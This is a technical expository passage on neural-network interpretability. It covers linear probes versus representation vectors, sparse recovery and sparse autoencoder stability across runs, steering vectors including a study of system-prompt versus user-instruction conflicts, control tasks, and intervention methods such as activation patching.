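bᵢ·h = f₁(bᵢ·a₁) + f₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + fₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

For probe bᵢ to read feature i accurately, bᵢ·aᵢ must be close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other feature j. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature's representation vector therefore has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probe vectors, but need not be nearly orthogonal to their representation vectors. In the example with two neurons, both probes are exact even though the representation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and the probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) are 135 degrees apart.

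Garg and colleagues prove that much stranger arrangements are possible. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, p and q, and let

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

Because p and q are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ, they contribute almost nothing to the products bᵢ·aⱼ, which are close to 1 for i = j and to 0 otherwise. If only a few features are active on each input and the vectors are close enough to orthogonal, every probe is accurate. But for λ = 3, each probe vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own feature's representation vector, an angle of 84 degrees. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors. Someone comparing the probe vectors would conclude that all the probes measure nearly the same thing, even if the features were unrelated.

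These arrangements require long vectors. For an exact probe, bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, so the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

1 / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and every reading is accurate to within ε, Garg and colleagues prove that this cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². They also prove that the cosine between two features' representation vectors is at most

εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

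and that the same limit applies to their probe vectors. When γ = 1 and ε approaches 0, each feature's probe and representation vectors coincide, and different features have orthogonal vectors. In the arrangement with λ = 3, the vectors have length √10, for which the lower bound on the first cosine is 0.1, so the arrangement is about as odd as its lengths allow.

Long probe vectors also magnify noise. If noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, the error in a reading is proportional to ‖bᵢ‖. A probe vector 84 degrees from a representation vector has to be about ten times as long as one parallel to it, so its error is about ten times as large. Arrangements with such large angles therefore put a network at some disadvantage. However, if the interference is mostly in a few directions, a tilted probe can be more accurate than a parallel one, as in the example with u.

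The distinction also matters for sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to compute feature values from h and another to rebuild h from those values. The two sets often differ, and researchers have been unsure which contains the "true" directions. Garg and colleagues explain that both can be right, since the first set corresponds to probe vectors and the second to representation vectors.

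### Three probe directions in Llama-3.1-8B

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that three common ways to fit a probe gave very different directions. They studied conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's message, such as when the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain English. They wrote 41 conflicts, each with a program to check which instruction the response followed, and tested each instruction in both the system prompt and the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of cases.

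The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted which side the model would follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues balanced the two outcomes, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Method | Best accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |
| Baseline without activations | 0.80 |

The baseline used only the identity of the conflict, the wording styles of the two instructions, and which side had which instruction. It did well because the model followed the system prompt much more often in some conflicts than in others, so the difference of means barely improved on predicting from the prompt alone. On two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the difference of means didn't improve on the baseline at all, while the discriminant beat it by 20 and 16 percentage points.

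Balp-Straffon and colleagues then measured the absolute cosine between each pair of directions and averaged it over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

- 0.022 between the difference of means and the discriminant
- 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression
- 0.296 between the discriminant and logistic regression

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.022 is not far above chance. The order was the same on the other two models.

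But the discriminant formula can produce such a small cosine from a single feature. Suppose the means differ by 1 along a direction with variance 1 and by 0.02 along a perpendicular direction with variance 0.0001. The difference of means is then (1, 0.02) and the discriminant is (1, 200), so their cosine is 0.025. For Gaussian activations, the difference of means classifies 69% of inputs correctly and the discriminant 87%, because the discriminant relies mostly on the second direction, where the means are two standard deviations apart rather than one. Haufe's formula converts the discriminant back to (1, 0.02), so it would be better to compare the three methods by their patterns than by their raw probe vectors.

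Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the directions as three different normals to the same separating hyperplane. A hyperplane has only one normal direction, so the three directions must belong to different hyperplanes. Their accuracies also differ, so they don't classify the inputs identically.

The probes may also not have found one general feature for "the system prompt will win". Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained discriminants on one category of instruction and tested them on other categories. The average accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than chance, and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. Within a category, the averages were 0.68 and 0.65.

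### Which directions steer behaviour

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. The natural choice for changing only one feature is that feature's representation vector, since adding the probe vector may change other features too.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. They excluded broken responses, because one setting appeared to raise compliance while 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of the remaining responses. Steering along the discriminant raised this only to 15.6%, although the discriminant separated the outcomes best at the layer they used. The best vector, an average of four logistic probes each fitted to one conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

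At a fixed strength, each of the four probes alone gave between 11% and 26%, while their average gave 39.5%. Each probe vector may contain a part that is specific to its conflict, which averaging would reduce. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe fitted to all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average and still steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try the difference of means, which is the better choice in theory, so we don't know whether it would have worked better here.

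Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-of-means steering of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the average difference. This fits the linear picture, in which every difference is parallel to a feature's fixed representation vector if the members of each pair differ only in that feature. Widely scattered differences suggest that other things are changing as well or, as Braun explains it, that one direction doesn't describe the behaviour well.

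Braun also extracted vectors for the same behaviour using seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered the model about equally well, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. Two vectors can have the same effect if they differ only in a component that doesn't influence the behaviour.

Pahde and colleagues used their directions to fine-tune image classifiers to ignore the inserted timestamp. Before the correction, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the evidence behind VGG16's decisions. Using the difference of means reduced this to 26%, but none of the four kinds of classifier weights reduced it below 54%. In two other networks, the difference of means was better by only a few percentage points.

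### Whether a probe has only learned its labels

A probe's accuracy might come from its training rather than from the feature. Suppose a layer encodes each word as its own vector, and we assign every word a random label, 0 or 1. As we saw, a probe can fit even random labels if there are few enough examples, which at d = 4,096 typically means up to 4,097 words. The probe will then also label the same words correctly in new sentences, so testing on new sentences would not reveal that the network never represented the labels.

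In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe is memorising individual words. A researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on random labels, giving each word the same label wherever it appears. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real property minus the accuracy on the random labels selectivity. Suppose a probe scores 95% on parts of speech. If the second probe scores 93% on the random labels, most of the first probe's success could be memorisation, but if the second scores 60%, memorisation is a poor explanation.

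The way a researcher randomises the labels matters. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the outcomes across examples, accuracy fell to about 0.50, which shows that their score wasn't an artefact of fitting many weights to limited data. But a probe that recognised only which conflict was in the prompt would also fall to 0.50, because shuffling breaks the link between conflict and outcome. The baseline of 0.80 is a better control for that possibility.

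Even this baseline may be too weak. It adds separate contributions from the conflict and from which side gave which instruction, so it can't represent a preference for one of the two instructions. If the model always answers in plain English when the alternative is JSON, it follows the system prompt exactly when the system prompt specifies plain English. The baseline would do no better than chance on that conflict, while a probe could succeed by detecting which format the system prompt specified. A baseline with a separate entry for each conflict in each arrangement would show how much of the 17-point gap remains.

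Control tasks have limits too. Selectivity depends on the probe as well as the network, so a stronger weight penalty or a smaller training set can change it. Random labels also can't show whether a probe relies on a correlated feature. A probe meant to detect questions could have high selectivity even if it mostly detects French, and we would need to test it on English questions and French statements to find out.

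A linear probe can also succeed on a property that the network doesn't store as a separate feature. If b₁ reads z and b₂ reads u, then b₁ + b₂ reads z + u, and the same method gives a probe for any other weighted sum. In the example with two neurons, b₁ + b₂ = (1, 0), so the probe for z + u has the same direction as the representation vector of z. A researcher with labels only for z + u would find a perfect probe and might conclude that the layer stores this sum as a feature. Neither the probe's accuracy nor its pattern would show that z and u are the stored features. Showing this would require further assumptions about the features, such as sparsity, or a causal test of what the later layers use.

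## Recovering more features than there are dimensions

If only a few features are active on each input, every feature's value may be recoverable even when the layer stores far more features than it has dimensions. This sparsity can also help identify the representation vectors, although in practice different training runs still produce partly different ones.

### Too many unknowns

If z is the list of the m feature values for one input and the columns of the d × m matrix A are the representation vectors, then

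h = Az

When m is greater than d, this equation has infinitely many solutions z, even if we know h and A exactly. The solutions fill a space of at least m − d dimensions, which is 995,904 for a million features and d = 4,096.

For example, take d = 2 and three features with representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third feature is active, with value 1, then h = (0.6, 0.8). The solutions of h = Az are

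z = (0.6t, 0.8t, 1 − t)

for every number t. If we know that only one feature is active, t must be 0, and we recover z = (0, 0, 1). If two features can be active at once, t = 1 is also possible, which gives z = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

More generally, suppose that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. Two k-sparse solutions differ by a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, and A maps that vector to zero. Because the corresponding columns are independent, the vector must be zero, so there is at most one k-sparse solution. Randomly drawn columns almost surely meet this condition when 2k ≤ d. So in principle, 4,096 dimensions are enough to recover 2,048 active features, however many features there are in total.

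Finding the solution by trying every possible set of active features is impractical, because with a million features and 50 active, there are about 3 × 10²³⁵ sets.

### Minimising the sum of absolute values

A much faster method is to choose the solution of h = Az with the smallest value of

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|

Standard software can do this by linear programming. In the example, the sum is 1 + 0.4t for t from 0 to 1 and greater than 1 for all other t, so it is smallest at t = 0 and the method correctly returns (0, 0, 1). Minimising the sum of squares instead gives t = ½ and z = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), with all three features active. Probes along the three representation vectors also make all three features look active, with readings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

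The method works if every nonzero v with Av = 0 has a smaller total absolute value on the active features than on the inactive ones. Adding v to z then increases the sum, because it adds the inactive total and subtracts at most the active total. In the example, v is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1). If only the third feature is active, the active total is 1 and the inactive total is 1.4, so the condition holds. If the first two are active, the totals are swapped and the method can fail. Given the activation from z = (0.6, 0.8, 0), it wrongly returns the third feature alone.

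### An image from 22 projections

In *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2004, published in 2006), Candes, Romberg and Tao gave a famous demonstration of this idea on a tomography problem. They took a standard simulated head and kept its Fourier transform only along 22 lines through the origin, with 512 samples on each. By the Fourier slice theorem, these samples contain the same information as 22 projections.

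Setting all the unmeasured frequencies to zero gave an image with severe artefacts. Candes and colleagues then looked for the image that matched the data and had the smallest total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

Σ √(D₁² + D₂²)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours in the two directions. This reconstruction was exact.

Infinitely many other images have the same 22 projections, because adding any ghost to the image leaves them unchanged. But the simulated head consists of a few regions of constant density, so most differences between neighboring pixels are zero, and adding any ghost evidently increased the total variation. Tissue in a real head is less uniform, so we shouldn't expect to reconstruct one exactly.

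Candes and colleagues also proved that minimising the sum of absolute values can recover a signal of length L from a random set of its frequencies. Recovery succeeds with high probability if the signal's number of nonzero entries is at most a small constant times the number of measured frequencies divided by log L. In their simulations, it succeeded more than 90% of the time when there were at least eight measurements per nonzero entry.

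The theorem doesn't cover the 22 lines because they weren't random, and the choice of frequencies can matter a great deal. For example, if a signal of length 10,000 has a spike at every hundredth position, its Fourier transform is nonzero only at every hundredth frequency. If we measure only the other 9,900 frequencies, every measurement is zero, and no method can recover the 100 spikes.

In a network, the neurons take the place of the measured frequencies. Each neuron's activation is one weighted sum of the m feature values, so the question is how many neurons we need to recover them.

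### How many dimensions linear probes need

Garg and colleagues compare two ways of reading features from h. The first finds the z with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that could have produced h, and its output is a nonlinear function of h. Classical results show that for some A with d of order k log(m/k), this method recovers every k-sparse z exactly.

The second is to use one linear probe per feature, with probe vectors b₁, …, bₘ. Each reading bᵢ·h must be within ε of zᵢ for every k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough. The table evaluates these expressions for a million features with 50 active. It uses natural logarithms and omits the constants, so the numbers are not actual dimensions.

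| Method | Order of d | Value for m = 1,000,000 and k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the sum of absolute values (enough) | k log(m/k) | 495 |
| Linear probes (necessary) | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 6,300 |
| Linear probes (enough) | k² log m | 34,500 |

Nonlinear recovery and linear probes both allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the dimension d. They differ mainly in how many dimensions they need as the number of active features, k, grows. Doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery but roughly quadruples them for linear probes.

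To prove that order k² log m is enough, we can choose each entry of A at random to be 1/√d or −1/√d, and use each representation vector as its own probe vector. The columns have length 1. The probability that the dot product of two given columns exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so if d is greater than (4/μ²) ln m, there is some choice of A for which no pair exceeds μ. The active features then shift any reading by less than kμ in total. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, with

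d = 4k² ln m / ε²

The lower bound comes from the m × m matrix of products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its rank is at most d, but it has to resemble the identity matrix, whose rank is m. A theorem of Noga Alon limits how low the rank of such a matrix can be. If d is too small, the theorem implies that any group of m/(4k + 1) features contains two that interfere, meaning that one shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k.

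The interference can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which relates the number of lines in a graph to the groups of points it contains, implies that this graph has many lines. Some probe must therefore receive interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so an input with those k features active produces an error greater than ε.

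The proof of this bound requires ε to be greater than k^(3/2)√(5/m). For a million features with 50 active, the error would have to be above 0.79, which would make the probes nearly useless. However, Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order that applies to this example if the features are yes-or-no, where a probe's output only has to be above some threshold when its feature is present and below it otherwise.

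It also explains why adding a bias and an activation function to a probe doesn't help much. If an increasing function of w·h + b separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, then w·h must already be higher for every input with the feature, so a threshold on w·h alone would separate them too. Minimising the sum of absolute values helps because it estimates all the features together, so one active feature can account for the raised readings of others.

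These guarantees cover the worst possible combination of active features, so they require many dimensions. With ε = ½, the construction above takes about 553,000 dimensions for a million features. In a typical combination, much of the interference cancels. With random representation vectors at d = 4,096 and 50 features active at value 1, the interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about 0.11. A threshold of ½ would then miss almost no active features and falsely detect about three inactive ones on each input. A network that can tolerate a few such mistakes may store far more features than the guarantees allow.

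### When the representation vectors are unknown

So far we have assumed that we know A. If we have only the activations, we must find A and z together, and whether this is possible depends on how the features are distributed.

Independent Gaussian features are the worst case. Different representation vectors can produce the same Gaussian cloud, not only in the plane, as we saw, but in any dimension. This is because Az = (AQᵀ)(Qz) for every rotation Q, and rotating independent standard Gaussians gives independent standard Gaussians. If an embedding exactly met LeJEPA's Gaussian target, we could therefore learn nothing from its density about which directions were features.

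Features that are independent but not Gaussian are easier to find. Suppose that there are as many features as dimensions and that each has variance 1. We first apply a linear map that gives the activations variance 1 in every direction, which makes the representation vectors perpendicular unit vectors. If feature i has excess kurtosis κᵢ, the readings along a unit vector w have excess kurtosis

κ₁(w·a₁)⁴ + κ₂(w·a₂)⁴ + … + κ_d(w·a_d)⁴

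The squares (w·aᵢ)² add up to 1, so this sum is largest in size when w points along the feature with the largest |κᵢ|. We can find that direction, then search the directions perpendicular to it, and repeat until we have every feature's direction. For example, with two features that are 1 or −1 equally often, the excess kurtosis is −2 along each feature's direction and −1 halfway between them.

This is a simple form of independent component analysis. The kurtosis method requires at most one κᵢ to be zero, while the general theorem requires only that at most one feature is Gaussian. The order and scale of the features remain unknown, because we can renumber them, or double aᵢ and halve zᵢ, without changing h. The method above also finds at most d features, and it assumes that they are independent. Features of text often aren't independent, since a text about jazz, for example, is also about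 music.

Dictionary learning assumes sparsity instead of independence, and it allows m to be greater than d. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which the answer is unique:

- Feature values are never negative, at most k are nonzero at once, and the representation vectors have length 1.
- ‖Av‖ is at least γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries.
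- For every set of k features, some inputs activate only those features, with values too varied to fit inside finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

Then no other dictionary with the same m and k fits the activations exactly, apart from reordering. Any dictionary with fewer vectors must use at least 2k of them on some inputs.

The case k = 2 shows why the first claim is true. Activations from features 1 and 2 spread over a plane, as do those from features 1 and 3. Another dictionary that fits the same activations has only finitely many pairs of vectors, so a single pair must span each plane. The two planes meet in the line along a₁, which is possible only if their pairs share a vector along that line. So a₁ must belong to the other dictionary too, and the same argument works for every other feature.

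The third condition is very strong, because no dataset could include more than a tiny fraction of the 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about dictionaries that are too small and fit the data only approximately. If no feature nearly always accompanies another, and a few other conditions hold, a dictionary of q vectors recovers every feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the q most common.

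The number of features this guarantees depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i², the number is of order √q, or about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072 vectors, ignoring constants. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the bound is probably far from tight.

When one feature implies another, activations no longer determine all the representation vectors. Let feature 1 be "music" and feature 2 be "jazz". For any λ ≥ 0,

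z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, but the vector for jazz is a₂ on the left and a₂ − λa₁ on the right. We can tell which texts are about jazz, but not which of the two vectors is the jazz direction.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers usually look for A with sparse autoencoders. If the activations determined the dictionary and training always found it, runs that differed only in their random seed would produce the same dictionary.

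Most later measurements of agreement are higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but they depend strongly on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three autoencoders with 8,192 directions each on Pythia-70m, a small language model. They called a direction stable if both of the other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same threshold for 96 autoencoders with 16,384 directions each on GPT-2, but required a match in at least 95% of the other runs.

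| Network | Active directions per input (k) | Stable directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (d = 768) | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-2 | 64 | 52% |
| GPT-2 | 80 | 50% |
| Pythia-70m (d = 512) | 64 | 64% |
| Pythia-70m | 128 | 56% |
| Pythia-70m | 256 | 3% |

The collapse at k = 256 is less surprising because the uniqueness argument requires 2k to be at most d, and k = 256 is exactly at that limit for Pythia-70m. Most of the directions in those runs were also almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

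On GPT-2, longer training reduced the share of directions that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, but this share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute values, instead of a fixed k, had almost no such directions, and 81% of their directions were stable. But they explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the fixed-k version with about as many active directions.

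Two training runs can also learn similar dictionaries but produce quite different values of z for the same activation vector. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* found an average cosine of 0.81 between matched directions from different runs. Yet for the same activation vector, the directions active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either.

### Why the runs disagree

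The autoencoder's design may be part of the problem. It computes feature values with one linear map followed by a threshold, so it is essentially a set of linear probes and has the limits that Garg and colleagues describe. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic activations for which h = Az holds exactly, with d = 768 and k ≈ 60 active features. In this setup, k² is about 3,600, well above d, while k log(m/k) is between about 240 and 320, well below d.

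The directions found by a standard autoencoder had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common features, but only 0.23 when there were 9,216. Choi and colleagues replaced the linear map with a separate optimisation for each activation vector, which penalises the sum of absolute values. They also corrected the shrinkage this penalty causes and discouraged duplicate directions. Their method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 features.

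So activations can determine a dictionary even when standard autoencoders fail to find it. On real activations from four small language and vision models, the new method's average cosine between runs was 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of autoencoder, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Its advantage over the best competitor was larger for agreement on the feature values, at 13.3%. Better optimisation therefore seems to remove some of the disagreement between runs on real networks, but not all of it.

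Some of the rest could arise because runs divide up the same subspaces differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues suggest. To test this, they simulated 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Different runs consistently found the other 80, but a direction for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders on different grounds. Their theorem predicts that a small dictionary finds the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders of nine sizes on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to size 131,072. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

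They also trained autoencoders on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. This makes it unlikely that the matches only reflect similarities between the texts, and it is good evidence that autoencoders find something real in these models, though many directions did not match.

A well-known objection to sparse autoencoders is that broad features seem to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found cases where the broad feature returned in still larger dictionaries. For example, the direction for words beginning with "a" became less accurate at intermediate sizes and then recovered. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they raised k, the number of active directions allowed, in the smaller autoencoders to match the largest, so the splitting may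 come from setting k too low.

Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence that the directions are correct. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that autoencoders that build their directions out of data points appeared to improve agreement because every run started in the same place. But low agreement does reveal some failures that other tests miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable directions collapsed, even though automatically generated descriptions of the directions could still score well.

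### Features that need several dimensions

The model h = Az gives each feature one number and one fixed direction, but some features don't fit this description. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations in Llama-3.1-8B for texts that differed mainly in one quantity. The days of the week lay around a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. When they moved activations gradually from one day or temperature to another, Llama's output probabilities changed smoothly, so Llama apparently uses these shapes.

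They propose replacing h = Az with a sum of points on curves or surfaces:

h = g₁(θ₁) + g₂(θ₂) + …

where only a few terms are present on each input, and θᵢ may be several numbers. The linear model is the special case in which every gᵢ(θᵢ) is a number times a fixed vector. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks follow the new model exactly. They also chose concepts that vary continuously, so their examples don't show what share of features are curved.

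Consider a hue that can be any angle θ on a circle, stored as

g(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

Treated as separate linear features, the two coordinates can't vary independently, because their squares always add up to 1. If all hues are equally common, rotating the axes also leaves the density unchanged, as it does for a round Gaussian. A sparse autoencoder with nonnegative values can reproduce the whole circle using four directions 90 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. The first direction can point anywhere, so different runs may end up with different but equally good sets. Bhalla and colleagues give this kind of freedom as one explanation for the disagreement between runs.

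It could also create false agreement. No matter how we rotate one set of four directions, each is within 45 degrees of a direction in the other set. Their cosine is then at least 0.707, so every direction would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even though the two runs divided the circle differently. Lim and colleagues checked for this error by comparing when matched directions were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for k = 64 and k = 128, so most of their matches seem genuine. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends a stricter check, which is to compare how removing each direction affects the network's output.

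Linear probes can work perfectly on a circular feature. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe pointing at Wednesday reads 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less than zero for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday, and similar probes work for the other six days. The full readings show that neighbouring days are close together, but someone who saw only the yes-or-no outputs might conclude that the layer stores seven separate features.

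## From stored features to the computation that uses them

Suppose we know every feature that a layer stores, every representation vector, and the exact activation vector for every input. We still can't say what the network computes, because that also depends on the weights of the later layers.

### Two networks with the same activations

Let a layer with two neurons produce h = (q, f), where q is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, and f is 1 for French and 0 for English. The next layer has three neurons,

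ReLU(h₁), ReLU(h₂) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

and the output is a weighted sum of them. Network A has output weights 0, 0 and 1, and network B has 1, 1 and −2.

| Input | h | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| English question | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| French statement | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| French question | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Network A detects French questions, while network B detects texts that are French or questions but not both. A probe along any direction in the first layer gives the same reading in both networks on every input. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer would also find the same features in both. Even probes on the three neurons of the next layer give the same readings, because the networks differ only in their output weights.

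The tomographic argument assumes that the features determine what the later layers compute. This is therefore false in general, and better data about h wouldn't make it true. Recording the outputs along with h would help, but only for activations in the data. If the data contained no French questions, B would look the same as a network that adds h₁ and h₂.

### Information that a network stores but doesn't use

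Network C has the same two layers, with output weights 1, 0 and 0. Its output is 1 for questions and 0 for statements. The probe (0, 1) still reads French perfectly, but changing f never changes the output. We can't detect this from the probe's accuracy, pattern or selectivity, because they depend only on h and the labels, which are the same for all three networks.

We should expect real networks to carry some unused information, since a layer can pass on much of its input whether or not anything later depends on it. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much gets through in convolutional networks, image classifiers in which each layer applies the same filters to many small patches of its input. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted the linear map that best rebuilds the patch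 from the layer's output. They then tested the map on 8,000 other images and scored it by R², the share of the patches' variance that the reconstruction captures.

The main experiment covered nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, R² was close to 1 for the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 0.1 to 0.4 for the last such layer. R² for that last layer was still 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0. These scores compare a layer's output with its own input, so they don't measure how much of the original image survives.

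Compression predicted R² more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression as the number of principal components that hold 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. When this ratio was below 1, R² was close to 1 at any depth. This fits the earlier result that n readings can determine an activation vector that stays within a known subspace of at most n dimensions. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical shapes had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively. For layers with this kind of bottleneck, larger nonlinear decoders recovered more, so the linear scores are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

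Averaged over layers, trained weights changed R² by between −0.10 and +0.04 compared with random weights, and the change was negative in 10 of 13 networks (the original nine and four trained on smaller image datasets). A layer with random weights therefore usually passes on slightly more about its input than a trained one. So being able to read something from a layer's output doesn't show that training put it there for later layers to use.

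The average changes are small because larger effects partly cancel. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random weights. Copying the singular vectors, which set the directions that a layer stretches or shrinks, raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the singular values, which set how much it stretches or shrinks them, lowered R² in all 13, as did matching how often each trained neuron is active.

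### Testing use by intervention

To find out whether a network uses a feature, we can change the feature's value in the activations and see whether the output changes. The table shows what happens in the three small networks when we change f from 0 to 1 and keep q fixed.

| Network | Output for an English question, before and after | Output for an English statement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
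| A | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| B | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 |
| C | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 |

The English question is enough to distinguish all three networks, but the English statement is not, because A's output stays the same even though A uses f. An intervention that has no effect on one input is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is unused, so we need to try the intervention on a variety of inputs.

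As with steering, we should move h along f's representation vector rather than a probe vector, whose direction also depends on how the probe was fitted. The new activation may never occur naturally. For example, h = (1, 1) would never occur if the data contained no French questions. We could learn about the later weights from the output at that point, but not about how the network handles its usual inputs.

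Activation patching avoids some of these problems by using an activation vector from another input. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied it to three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In one prompt, a linguist will see a student, and a second sentence restates this in the passive but stops before its last word, which should be "linguist". They ran the model on a version with "actor" in place of "linguist", but replaced its activation vector at one layer and one token with the vector from the linguist prompt. If that vector carries the subject's identity to the output, the answer should move from "actor" towards "linguist".

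In early layers the patch worked at the subject's own token, and in late layers it worked at the final token. A probe might well still read the subject at its own token in a late layer. But by then the model has already copied the information to the final token, so changing the original has little effect on the answer.

Derivatives require less computation, because they describe how small changes in h affect the later layers without a separate run for each change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early work on the Jacobian lens, a linear readout that averages matrices of such derivatives over many token positions. An average can hide a feature that has opposite effects on different inputs. In network B, raising h₁ raises the output when h₁ and h₂ are positive with a sum below 1, and lowers it by the same amount when the sum is above 1. If half the inputs were on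 each side, the average derivative would be zero. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's version groups the activations into clusters and computes a separate matrix for each, but then combines these into a single linear map. They say the main benefit of clustering is that clusters with poor readouts can be discarded.

### Probes built from a model of the representation

Zhang and McCoy also used interventions to test a more detailed account of how features combine. If the layer had only one feature for each word, it couldn't distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". It could have unrelated features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but this would need a separate vector for every combination. A tensor product representation instead gives each word a vector fᵢ and each role, such as subject or object, a vector rᵢ. It multiplies the two and adds up the results:

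M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Zhang and McCoy assume that the activation vector is h = W vec(M) + b, where vec(M) lists the entries of the matrix M, and W and b are constant.

To find the word in role j, we need a vector uⱼ whose dot product is 1 with rⱼ and 0 with every other role vector. Then Muⱼ = fⱼ. For example, if the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the vectors for reading them are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The vectors used to write words into roles differ from those used to read them out, just as representation vectors differ from probe vectors.

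A probe for the word in role j then takes three steps:

1. Apply the pseudoinverse of W to h − b to estimate M.
2. Multiply by uⱼ to get an estimate of the word's vector.
3. Take the dot product with each word's vector to score the candidates.

Each step is linear apart from a constant offset, so together they make one linear probe, and nobody has to train a separate probe for each role. Zhang and McCoy still specified the words and roles by hand and trained W, b and the vectors to fit real activations.

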